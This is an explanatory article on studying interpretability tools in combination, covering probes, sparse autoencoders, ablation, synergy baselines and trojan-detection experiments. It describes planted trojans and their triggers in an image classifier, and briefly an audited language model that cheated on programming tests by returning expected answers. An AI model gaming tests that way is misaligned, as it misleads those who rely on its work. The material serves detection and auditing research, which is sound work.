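# Studying the combined effects of multiple interpretability tools on a single network

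## The main interpretability tools and the case for studying them together

Interpretability research develops methods for explaining, in understandable terms, how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write the rules the network learns, and a network can pass every test while relying on a shortcut or bias that the tests missed. Researchers have built many tools for examining networks, but they have mostly introduced and tested them one at a time. An investigator examining a real network may well use several. Researchers have studied how well each tool works alone much more than whether a second tool reveals new facts, repeats the first tool's findings or misleads the investigator.

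### Activations and units

Each layer of a neural network combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers inside the network for a particular input are called its activations. White-box tools read or change a network's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs.

Several of the tools below describe one part of a network at a time, which we call a "unit". A unit can be a single neuron, a channel, or a direction. In an image classifier, a channel is the grid of numbers that one small filter produces as it slides across the image. A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space as h, the vector of a layer's activations on some input. The direction's activation is the dot product v · h, a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer. A single neuron corresponds to a direction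 with a one in one place and zeros elsewhere.

Directions matter because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The same network has a car detector in one layer, then spreads the car information in the next layer across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Anyone who finds a suspected "dog" neuron in such a network therefore has reason to check what else activates it, and the neuron makes a convenient test case for each tool.

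### Synthetic images and real ones

Feature synthesis creates an image that strongly activates a chosen target, such as one unit or the score of one output class. It requires a trained network but no dataset. The procedure starts with an image x of random noise, computes how the target's value a(x) would change with each pixel, and adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases a(x). It repeats this update, x ← x + η∇a(x), many times, where η is the step size. When the target is a single unit, the method is usually called feature visualization.

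Without further constraints, the optimisation tends to produce high-frequency noise that excites the unit but doesn't resemble anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about the same classifier, also called GoogLeNet, describes the remedies, which are penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, jittering and rotating the image between steps, or restricting the search to images that a generative model could produce. The last remedy gives the most realistic pictures, but it makes it hard to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the generative model.

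The article gives a real example in unit 143 of a middle layer, a suspected dog detector. Plain optimisation gave an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several images together, with an added reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had a fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported the reading that the unit detects fur texture. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

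Exemplar analysis records a unit's activation on every image in a dataset and returns the images that activate it most. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) turned the inspection of these images into a measurement called network dissection. They marked the regions of each image where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, and compared them with the regions that a separate vision model assigned to each of 1,825 visual concepts. A concept's score is the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, and each unit takes the label of its best-scoring concept. In a network trained to recognise scenes, one unit was labelled an airplane detector with a score of 9%, although the training data had no label for airplanes as objects.

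Exemplars can show only what the dataset contains, and the top-ranked ones can make a unit seem more selective than it is. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) described a channel whose strongest images were dog faces but which also responded to flowers. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and found that 59 of its 60 strongest images were monarch butterflies. But there were 1,241 monarch photographs in all, so most ranked lower, and 72 did not activate the unit at all. Volunteers identified another AlexNet unit's synthesised images as "dogs", and its strongest photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, yet the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

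Olah and colleagues argue that synthesis and exemplars together are already quite strong evidence. Every element of a synthesised image is there because it raised the activation, so the image establishes a causal link. The exemplars show how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs and whether a second kind of stimulus also activates it. The researchers base this argument on units they studied by hand, including a dog-head detector, and did not measure how much the second tool improved anyone's judgement.

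### Probes, attribution and sparse autoencoders

A probe starts from a property, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, rather than from a unit. The investigator runs labelled photographs through the network, records one layer's activations h, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier is commonly a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a dog as s(w · h + b), where w and b are learned and the function s maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This gives the investigator a direction w and an accuracy on photographs held out from training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes of this kind and reported that the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

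High accuracy shows that the layer's activations contain enough information to tell dogs from everything else in the sample. The suspected unit may contribute little to that accuracy, because w can draw on hundreds of other neurons. High accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that researchers have taken a good score to indicate different things, including the quality of the representation and how easily information can be read from it. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, points out that a probe may fail even when the activations carry the property, because the probe is too small to pick it up.

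Attribution works on one input at a time. Given a photograph and an output, such as the score for "retriever", it assigns a number to each part of the photograph. In the simplest saliency map, the number for a pixel is the size of the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. If the map is bright over the muzzle, the score is sensitive to that region, but the map doesn't show what any unit computes from it. Researchers can run the same calculation on internal activations to estimate how much the suspected dog unit contributed to the score. In both cases, the derivative describes small changes around a single image. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's own parameters.

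With each of these tools the investigator has to choose a unit, a property or an image beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes units of its own. Its input is a large sample of activations from one place in the network. For each activation vector h, an encoder computes a list z that is several times longer than h, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the entries of z as the weights. In the standard version, training minimises

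‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of z to zero, so only a few of the m learned units are active for any one input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, the method might learn separate directions for dogs and for cars.

Researchers usually name an SAE's learned units by gathering the inputs that activate each one most, so using an SAE in practice already involves exemplar analysis and is limited by the dataset those inputs come from. Barez and colleagues also report that many SAE units may be illusory or play no causal role. Another failure is absorption, in which a general unit doesn't activate on cases that a more specific unit covers. A "dog" unit might fail to activate on poodles because a "poodle" unit activates instead, and an investigator who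 trusted the label could wrongly conclude that the network does not group poodles with dogs.

### Ablation and steering

Investigators have to interfere with a unit to find out what it does for the network. In ablation, they set the unit's activation to zero, leave the rest of the network alone and measure how behaviour on a test set changes. Räuker and colleagues give the example that if a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, the network should classify dogs worse without it.

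Bau and colleagues ran this test on their scene classifier, using a balanced two-way task in which guessing scores 50%. Removing the four most important of 512 units in one layer cut accuracy at recognising a ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. Removing those 20 barely changed accuracy over all 365 scene classes. Network dissection labelled the four units as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Both tools were needed to show what the units detect and that the network depends on them.

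Steering adds a direction d to the activations: h ← h + αd, where α sets the strength. Bau and colleagues used an early form of steering on a network that generates pictures of churches. Activating 20 "door" units made doors appear on buildings, for instance in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limits of both ablation and steering. Ablation suggests that a unit is necessary on the inputs tested, though another unit might compensate on different inputs. Steering suggests that a direction is sufficient in a given context, though it may bypass the computation that normally produces the activation. Investigators also cannot infer the size of an intervention's effect from a probe. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the two for SAE units in several models. For directions picked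 by one selection method, the median size of the estimated steering effect was only 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient. The paper also proves that a probe completely misses an ablation's effect when the ablation changes only positions the probe does not read.

So the tools can give results on the suspected dog unit that seem to conflict even when none of them is wrong. Suppose the synthesised images show fur, the exemplars are all retrievers, a probe on the layer separates dogs almost perfectly, and ablating the unit changes nothing. One explanation that fits all four results is that the unit tracks fur, most furry things in the dataset are dogs, and other units carry enough information about dogs to compensate when this one is removed. An investigator would have labelled the unit a dog detector from the exemplars alone, or irrelevant from the ablation alone.

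### Methods that act during training

These tools are all post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to a network that already exists. Intrinsic methods instead change the architecture or the training to make the finished network easier to read. A concept bottleneck model, for example, routes every decision through a layer of concepts that people specified beforehand, so one unit stands for "dog" by design. The model loses accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something useful. Weight-sparse training, another intrinsic method, sets all but the largest weights to zero after each step. Barez and colleagues report that when fewer than 1% of the weights remain nonzero, the parts of the network responsible for a given task become much smaller and easier to isolate, but the network performs worse for its size and takes substantially more computation to train. The method is still hard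 to extend past tens of millions of nonzero weights.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) contrasts post hoc analysis, which leaves the network free to compute its outputs from anything in its activations, with architectural methods such as sparse activation functions, which restrict how the network computes without fixing what its parts mean. Someone must therefore still find out which unit, if any, represents dogs in a network with sparse weights. Intrinsic and post hoc methods are thus natural to combine, and Räuker and colleagues observe that almost any intrinsic method could be used with almost any post hoc method.

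They cite a few successes. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, improved the results of feature synthesis on the network's neurons. In another study, combining sparsity with post hoc analysis of neurons helped a person edit a model. Barez and colleagues describe a recent example in which Draye and colleagues retrained a language model so that each attention head, a component that moves information between words, drew on only a few words at a time. A post hoc trace of how units influenced one another then passed through fewer intermediate components. Such combinations do not always help, however. The 2022 survey also mentions a study that applied network dissection to pruned networks and found their individual neurons no more interpretable than before pruning.

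### The argument for combinations

Räuker and colleagues briefly made the general case for studying tools together near the end of their survey. They wrote that the large majority of interpretability work studies techniques individually, and that they knew of no work dedicated to thoroughly studying how methods interact. Barez and colleagues have since noted that researchers increasingly chain tools, for instance by analysing a network's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check it. But chaining two tools does not by itself measure what the second one contributed.

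Image classifiers improved enormously on ImageNet during the 2010s through a combination of batch normalization, residual connections, deeper architectures and other advances, rather than any single technique. By analogy, Räuker and colleagues conclude in their survey that we should not expect the best progress in interpretability to come from isolated methods either. There is a similar precedent in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In 2017 Hessel and colleagues built an agent called Rainbow by combining existing improvements to deep Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each available action will bring. Rainbow greatly improved on the previous state of the art without introducing a new technique.

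Both precedents depended on a single agreed score, which interpretability lacks. For ImageNet, the score was the share of test photographs that a network classified correctly, and for Rainbow, it was the points an agent earned in a standard set of Atari video games. An engineer could add a component, retrain the system and see how the score changed. The tools described above return a picture, a ranking of photographs, an accuracy, a heat map and a change in behaviour, which can't be added together. Räuker and colleagues acknowledged in the same survey that widely accepted benchmarks did not exist, and Olah and colleagues had written two years earlier that the field had no shared sense of how to evaluate its work. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, later told the podcast AXRP that the field was largely "pre-paradigmatic", and that benchmarks and practical applications give a clearer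 signal of progress than open-ended exploration. Barez and colleagues still count evaluation methods and safety benchmarks among the field's most pressing open problems.

A second difference is that the components of an image classifier or of Rainbow are parts of one system, and training adjusts them to each other. With interpretability tools, it is mostly the investigator who combines the results and decides what to believe when a probe and an ablation conflict, and no training process tunes that decision. The analogies are a good reason to run experiments on combinations of tools, but only weak evidence that any particular combination will help.

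Räuker and colleagues endorsed a partial substitute for the missing score. Someone deliberately trains a flaw into a network, such as a trojan (a wrong behaviour set off by a specific trigger), and investigators try to find it with the tools under test. Because the planted flaws are known in advance, the share that investigators recover can serve as a common measure for one tool or several together.

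## How to define and measure a combined effect

In an experiment with planted flaws, let S(T) be the share of investigations in which an investigator with the set of tools T correctly identifies the planted flaw. S(none) is the rate without any of the tools under test, S(A) is the rate with tool A, and S(AB) is the rate with A and B together.

These rates are comparable only if the flaws, the investigators and the definition of a correct answer stay the same. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) asked people to pick a trojan's trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) had an AI agent investigate 56 language models with planted behaviours. The agent submitted ten predictions per investigation, and any one correct prediction counted as a success. A tool that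 produces many false leads therefore does less harm than it would if the agent had only one guess. The agent could always chat with the model, and with chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. That rate serves as S(none), so the experiment measures what each tool adds to chatting.

### Marginal value, coverage and redundancy

The marginal value of a tool x, given the tools T already in use, is S(T with x) − S(T). Interference occurs when this value is negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) defines interference the same way for the components of AI agents, such as planning instructions and memory.

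In an invented example, 20 networks each contain one planted flaw. Equally skilled investigators find 4 of the flaws with no tools, 8 with tool A, 7 with tool B and 10 with both, so the success rates are 0.20, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.50. B's marginal value is 0.15 for an investigator with no other tool and 0.10 for one who already has A.

Coverage is the set of flaws that a tool, or a set of tools, can reveal, and it cannot be worked out from success rates alone. Suppose that everybody finds the same 4 flaws without tools, and that A then adds 4 flaws and B adds 3. If B's 3 are all among A's 4, the pair finds 8, and B is redundant once A is in use. If A and B add entirely different flaws, the pair finds 11. The 10 in the example would fit an overlap of one flaw, but experimenters can check this only if they record the results for each flaw as well as the totals. Redundancy can also run in only one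 direction. If A reveals every flaw that B does and some that B misses, A is still worth adding to B.

### Three baselines for synergy

A combination is synergistic if its result is better than a baseline predicts from the separate results, so whether it counts as synergistic can depend on the baseline. Pharmacologists have argued for decades about which baseline to use. *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015) reviews three that can also be applied to interpretability tools, with success rates in place of drug effects.

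| Baseline | Predicted S(AB) | Value in the example | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single tool | the larger of S(A) and S(B) | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Additivity | S(A) + S(B) − S(none) | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Independence | 1 − (1 − S(A))(1 − S(B)) / (1 − S(none)) | 0.5125 | −0.0125 |

Someone deciding whether to use two tools together would naturally compare the pair with the better tool alone. This is the easiest baseline to beat, because the pair will usually do better even if the tools just find different flaws. Foucquier and Guedj therefore consider a positive result very limited evidence of synergy.

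Additivity compares the joint gain with the sum of the separate gains. The difference is the interaction, S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(none), which is −0.05 here. The formula adds S(none) back because S(A) and S(B) both include the 4 easy flaws, which would otherwise count twice. Investigators who only pool what each tool finds can at best match the additive baseline, which is the 11 flaws found when the two sets don't overlap. A positive interaction between two useful tools therefore requires more than pooling, such as a flaw that becomes visible only when somebody reads the two outputs together. The baseline is unusable for strong tools when it predicts a success rate above 1, as it does with rates of 0.70 and 0.60 and an S(none) of 0.10, which give 1.20.

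Under the independence baseline, which pharmacologists call Bliss independence, each tool catches a fixed share of the flaws that would otherwise be missed. Investigators without tools miss 0.80 of the flaws. Tool A catches 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 of these, and tool B catches 0.15/0.80 = 0.1875. Together they should leave 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.8125 = 0.4875 of the flaws unfound, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.5125. The pair's observed rate, 0.50, is slightly lower. The overlap expected from two unrelated tools therefore accounts for 0.0375 of the 0.05 shortfall from additivity.

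The baselines can disagree more sharply than this. Liu tested a small language model on questions that require facts from several documents, scoring the answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones. An agent that could call external functions scored 0.284. Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.217, and adding a self-evaluation prompt instead lowered it to 0.212. If these effects were additive, an agent with both additions would score 0.145, but it scored 0.271. The interaction is strongly positive, at 0.126, even though the agent did slightly worse than with neither addition. A positive interaction can thus mean only that two harmful additions do less harm together than additivity predicts. When Liu repeated the test with ten random seeds, the interaction shrank to 0.045.

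Foucquier and Guedj conclude that no single method suits every situation. *CombPDX*, a statistical framework for drug experiments on mice, calculates all three baselines, and a study of interpretability tools could do the same from four conditions (no tools, A, B and both). The study would need a large sample, however. With the rates in the example and 100 investigations per condition, the standard error would be about 0.07 for the gain over the best single tool and 0.09 for the interaction. For an interaction of −0.05 to be twice its standard error, the study would need about 1,400 investigations per condition.

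### Flaws that are hard for both tools

Independence sounds like a neutral assumption, but it fails whenever some flaws are harder than others for both tools. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked this out for methods of finding software faults. Let m_A(i) be the probability that one application of A misses flaw i, and m_B(i) the same for B. Suppose that, for any particular flaw, A's success does not affect B's. The chance that both miss flaw i is then m_A(i) × m_B(i), and averaging over all the flaws gives

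average of (m_A × m_B) = (average of m_A) × (average of m_B) + covariance of m_A and m_B.

The first term on the right is the independence prediction. If the flaws that A tends to miss are also hard for B to find, the covariance is positive and the pair misses more flaws than independence predicts. If A tends to catch the flaws that B misses, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer. When B is a second run of A, the covariance is the variance of m_A, which cannot be negative. Running the same method twice therefore misses more flaws than independence predicts, unless every flaw is equally hard for A to find.

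Littlewood and colleagues estimated these quantities from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested the programs' behaviour. In the second program, readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and testers missed 49.3%, so 21.7% would escape both methods if the misses were independent. But the two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of readers and 28% of testers missed another. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to 17.9%. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, and the estimate was 19.9%, compared with 19.4% under independence. No student used both methods, so these figures would not capture any effect of reading the code on how someone then tests it.

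### Dividing the credit between tools

B's marginal value is 0.15 without A and 0.10 with A, so neither number is obviously B's contribution. The Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint gain among team members, averages a tool's marginal value over every order in which the tools could be added. In the example, A adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 if it comes second, for an average of 0.175. B adds 0.15 or 0.10, for an average of 0.125. The two shares sum to 0.30, the total gain from using both tools instead of none. Each share equals the tool's separate gain plus half of the interaction.

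With n tools, the Shapley value of tool x is

φ(x) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ S(T with x) − S(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain x, and |T| is the number of tools in T. The factor in front is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the tools in T come before x. The calculation needs a success rate for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, which soon becomes expensive.

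Liu ran all 32 subsets of five agent components on the document questions. Function calling had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning −0.029, so planning lowered the score on average. These averages can hide a change of sign. Step-by-step reasoning had a value of +0.028, but it lowered the score by about 0.07 when added to function calling alone and raised it by 0.094 when added to function calling, planning and self-evaluation. Someone choosing the next tool for an investigation needs its marginal value given the tools already in use, which can have the opposite sign from its Shapley value.

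The result also depends on the quantity being divided. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies Shapley values to the tools of an AI agent, but scores each subset by how similar the agent's response is to its response with all the tools. This measures a tool's influence on the answer, whether or not the answer is right. A tool that led the agent to a false conclusion would receive a positive value, whereas its value would be negative if the calculation used success rates.

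### Four ways of combining tools

S(AB) depends on how the investigator combines A and B. The simplest way is to show all the outputs at once and let the investigator combine them. Casper and colleagues did this with nine feature synthesis tools and an image classifier containing 12 trojans. They surveyed 100 people about each tool's images, and another 100 about the images from all nine tools together. The combined survey had the best average result, but not by a statistically significant margin.

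A second way is to choose one tool for each case. A perfect chooser would match the best single tool on every flaw, but could never find a flaw that requires two tools' outputs together. Real choosers also make mistakes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) imitates them by picking among probes using validation data, which are examples held back for such choices.

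Merging turns several outputs into one answer by a fixed rule. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, merged methods that search a language model for a circuit, the set of internal connections responsible for a task. Each method scores every connection. Taking the highest score across methods roughly keeps any connection that at least one method selects, and taking the lowest keeps only those that all of them select. Taking the mean worked best. The scores must be on a common scale to be merged this way, and these three methods all approximated the same measurement.

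Even so, merging did not reliably help. The competition's private test covered three model-task pairs, and its main measure was how well the selected circuits performed the task by themselves. Merging averaged 1.59, the same as the strongest of the three methods alone. It scored higher than that method on two pairs but lower on the third, with 0.79 compared to 1.15.

The last way is to run the tools in sequence, so that the first tool's output shapes what the second does. Mondorf and colleagues used the scores from a fast method as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. This raised the average to 1.75, and merging the resulting scores with those of the three fast methods raised it to 1.83. None of the combinations improved on the baseline's average on the competition's other measure, how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.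 Mondorf and colleagues compared the sequence with the fast method alone, so some of the gain may come from edge pruning itself rather than from the starting point. S(AB) is also incomplete notation for tools run in sequence, because running A then B may give a different result from running B then A.

### More evidence and more time

An investigator with two tools usually has more evidence than an investigator with one. In the surveys by Casper and colleagues, people judging a single tool saw ten images per question, while the combined survey included the images from all nine tools. A better score in the combined survey could come from the variety of the images or from their number. Showing people ten images drawn from a mixture of tools would distinguish between these explanations.

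For a pair of tools, the corresponding control compares AB with AA and BB, where AA means spending the whole effort on A. Littlewood and colleagues estimated that in the second program, two rounds of code reading would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected and two rounds of testing 32.9%, while one round of each would leave 17.9%. The mixture also left fewer faults undetected in the first program, 19.9% against 23.5% and 28.2%, even though the two methods overlapped slightly more there than independence predicts. They proved that if two rounds of A are as effective as two rounds of B, one round of each is more effective than two rounds of either. Without that condition, two rounds of the stronger tool can be more effective than the mixture. If investigators in the invented example reached 0.52 by spending twice as long on A, they would do better not to use B, despite its marginal value of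 0.10.

Skipping this control can make tools appear synergistic when they are not. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug that has a 25% effect at one dose and a 91% effect at twice the dose. If the two halves of the double dose are treated as different drugs, independence predicts a combined effect of only about 44%, so the drug appears to be synergistic with itself. Littlewood and colleagues found the reverse for repeated searches, because their model treats each round as a fresh attempt, whereas the drug's effect accelerates as the dose rises. Investigators' results could follow the drug's pattern if they spend their first hour learning to use a tool and find most of the flaws in the second. Pharmacologists have another baseline, Loewe additivity, which compares the doses needed to reach the same effect and so counts a drug combined with itself as exactly additive. The equivalent for interpretability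 would require success rates for each tool at several levels of effort.

Keeping both time and evidence equal across conditions is also hard. Sheshadri and colleagues stopped their agent after it had written 25,000 tokens, or fragments of words, and ran it 16 times for each model and set of tools. Tool outputs did not count towards the limit, so the agent wrote the same amount in each condition but could read very different amounts, and some tools ran many prompts through the model in a single call. A fixed limit also changes the meaning of marginal value, because effort spent on a new tool is no longer available for the old ones. The measured value is therefore the new tool's benefit minus whatever the agent would have gained from the work it stopped doing.

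Liu checked whether the length of the added instructions mattered by replacing the components with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with two real components averaged 0.198, and padded agents averaged 0.031. But the padded score is close to the 0.047 of an agent with no components, which suggests that the padded agents had lost function calling too. Adding padding to an agent that kept function calling would have tested more directly whether length caused the interference.

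### What the tools reveal and what the investigator concludes

Adding B cannot remove anything from A's output, so the evidence available to an investigator who runs both in full can only grow. The success rate can still fall, because somebody has to recognise the evidence. Let R(T) be the share of flaws for which the outputs contain enough evidence, c(T) the investigator's success rate on those flaws, and g(T) the success rate on the rest, through guessing or other means. Then

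S(T) = R(T) × c(T) + (1 − R(T)) × g(T).

Suppose that g is zero, A reveals 60% of the flaws, and the investigator recognises two-thirds of those, so the success rate is 0.40. Adding B raises the share revealed to 80%, but the investigator recognises only half of those because there is twice as much to read. The success rate is still 0.40, so B looks redundant even though it revealed another 20% of the flaws.

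Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between the two stages the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE tool gave the agent a useful clue by surfacing units related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and failed to identify the behaviour. Scoring the tool's output separately from the agent's final answer lets researchers distinguish this kind of failure from one in which the tool found nothing.

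## Coverage: different tools find different flaws

Casper and colleagues published separate results for each of the 12 trojans in their experiment, so readers can compare the coverage of their nine feature synthesis tools.

### The 12 trojans

The network was a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by altering a small fraction of the photographs or their labels, then training the network for two more passes over the data.

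Four of the trojans respond to a patch. The researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed the label, in this case to "bullfrog". Another four respond to a style. For these, the researchers redrew whole photographs in the style of a source image, such as a picture of jellybeans or elephant skin. The last four respond to an everyday object already in the photograph, so the researchers changed only the labels. After training, the network often classified photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Apples, sandwiches and donuts trigger the other three.

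Half of the patches and styles work on any photograph, and the rest work only on photographs of a single class. A green star, for example, makes the network mistake a wallet for an orangutan. On new photographs, the patch trojans succeeded 92 to 98% of the time and the style trojans 82 to 100%. The natural-object trojans succeeded only 31 to 43% of the time. The network's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

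### Nine ways to reconstruct a trigger

The tools all start from the class that a trojan makes the network output, such as "cicada", and search for images that push the network towards it. The investigator therefore already knows which class to suspect, but would not know this for an unknown flaw. The tools differ in the kinds of image they can produce or favour, and researchers call these built-in preferences priors.

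Four of the tools are versions of feature visualization. Two generate images that maximise the target class's score, and the other two visualise ten neurons in the last hidden layer that contribute strongly to that score. In each pair, one tool builds its images from waves of different frequencies (a Fourier representation). The other uses a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position and tends to produce smoother shapes.

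The adversarial patch method optimises the pixels of a small patch while pasting it at random positions into different photographs, so the patch has to work against any background. TABOR, a trojan detection tool, also searches for a pattern that causes the error, but it penalises larger patterns. Its inventors used it successfully on triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger ones.

Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) are patches made by an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. RFLA-Perturb adjusts the generator's internal activations until the patch fools the classifier. RFLA-Gen, which Casper and colleagues introduced, retrains the generator itself so that it can produce many different patches. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes TABOR's prior as weak and RFLA's as strong. A strong prior makes the images recognisable,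 but if the generator cannot easily draw the trigger, it may draw something else that is just as recognisable.

The ninth tool, also new, returns real photographs. SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings", first synthesises ten patches the way RFLA-Perturb does. It runs them and 265,457 natural images through the classifier and compares their activations in the last hidden layer. It then selects the 300 natural images most similar to the synthetic patches, excluding any that have the target class among the classifier's top ten predictions. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target class.

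SNAFUE can find only triggers that resemble something in its image collection, and it can miss even those. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection, the correct one appeared among the final ten images in only two cases. The tool also found errors that nobody had planted. In tests on a smaller classifier, pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope could make the network classify the envelope as a carton. SNAFUE also found working patches for all nine earlier attacks of this kind that the researchers knew of, which people had designed by hand.

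### Which trojans people identified

For each tool and trojan, Casper and colleagues generated 100 images and kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. They ran ten surveys, one for each tool and one for all the tools combined, each with a different 100 people. The question about the fork trojan had eight options, and the wrong ones were a car, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a faucet and a stapler. The donut question was harder because its wrong answers were all other baked goods.

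People can score below the 12.5% expected from guessing if the images resemble one of the wrong options. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the right trigger with each of the five most successful tools and in the combined survey. "Class CPPN" is the CPPN version of feature visualization applied to the target class.

| Trojan | Class CPPN | Adversarial patch | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | All nine tools |
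|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji (patch) | 97 | 26 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 70 |
| Clownfish (patch) | 75 | 54 | 93 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
| Green star (patch) | 73 | 63 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Strawberry (patch) | 1 | 49 | 10 | 69 | 9 | 35 |
| Jaguar (style) | 21 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Elephant skin (style) | 0 | 3 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
| Jellybeans (style) | 1 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wood grain (style) | 0 | 14 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
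| Fork (natural object) | 83 | 90 | 98 | 1 | 71 | 88 |
| Apple (natural object) | 69 | 1 | 61 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| Sandwich (natural object) | 25 | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Donut (natural object) | 4 | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 | 45 |
| Average | 37 | 30 | 47 | 42 | 39 | 49 |

The other four tools did worse. The CPPN images of inner neurons averaged 24% and TABOR 18%, while the two Fourier versions of feature visualization averaged 12% each, about the same as guessing.

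The averages don't show the very large differences between tools on individual trojans. RFLA-Gen is a variant of RFLA-Perturb, yet 98% of people identified the fork from RFLA-Perturb's images and only 1% from RFLA-Gen's. RFLA-Gen did better on the strawberry patch, which 69% identified from its images, compared with 10% from RFLA-Perturb's. Casper and colleagues found such successes and failures difficult to predict.

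If a trojan counts as found when more than half of the people identified it, RFLA-Perturb found six, class CPPN and RFLA-Gen five each, SNAFUE four and the adversarial patch method three. Together they found all eight of the patch and natural-object trojans. RFLA-Perturb found all four of SNAFUE's trojans, so SNAFUE was redundant by this count, perhaps because it starts from the same kind of patch. But a threshold is a crude measure of coverage. SNAFUE's photographs raised the success rate for the apple from 61% to 97%, which doesn't change the count because both rates are above half.

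The two tools with the highest averages, RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen, found seven trojans between them and missed the green star. Class CPPN and RFLA-Gen found all eight, although class CPPN ranked fourth on average. This pair looks best partly because it was chosen and judged on the same 12 trojans. Still, the example shows how a tool with a lower average can be the better choice to combine with another tool.

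Casper and colleagues also gave each single tool's test to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any tool. For the sandwich, its confidence was 15% with RFLA-Perturb's images, from which 99% of people had identified the sandwich correctly. With the adversarial patches, its confidence was 95%, though only 3% of people had answered correctly. A tool's measured coverage therefore depends heavily on who or what interprets its output.

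### How much the combined survey shows

Later accounts of the experiment leave out that the combined survey's lead was not statistically significant. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* states that combinations succeeded more than any individual method. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as showing that ensembles tend to outperform single methods. The experiment tested only one ensemble, which led RFLA-Perturb by 1.3 percentage points before rounding.

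In a survey of 100 people, the success rate for a single trojan has a standard error of up to 5 points. The difference between two surveys has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so it may have to reach 14 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The averages over 12 trojans are more precise. If each person's answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between the combined survey and RFLA-Perturb is about 1.5 points. Under that assumption, a 3-point lead would have been significant, and the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points. These thresholds would be higher if some people were consistently better than others.

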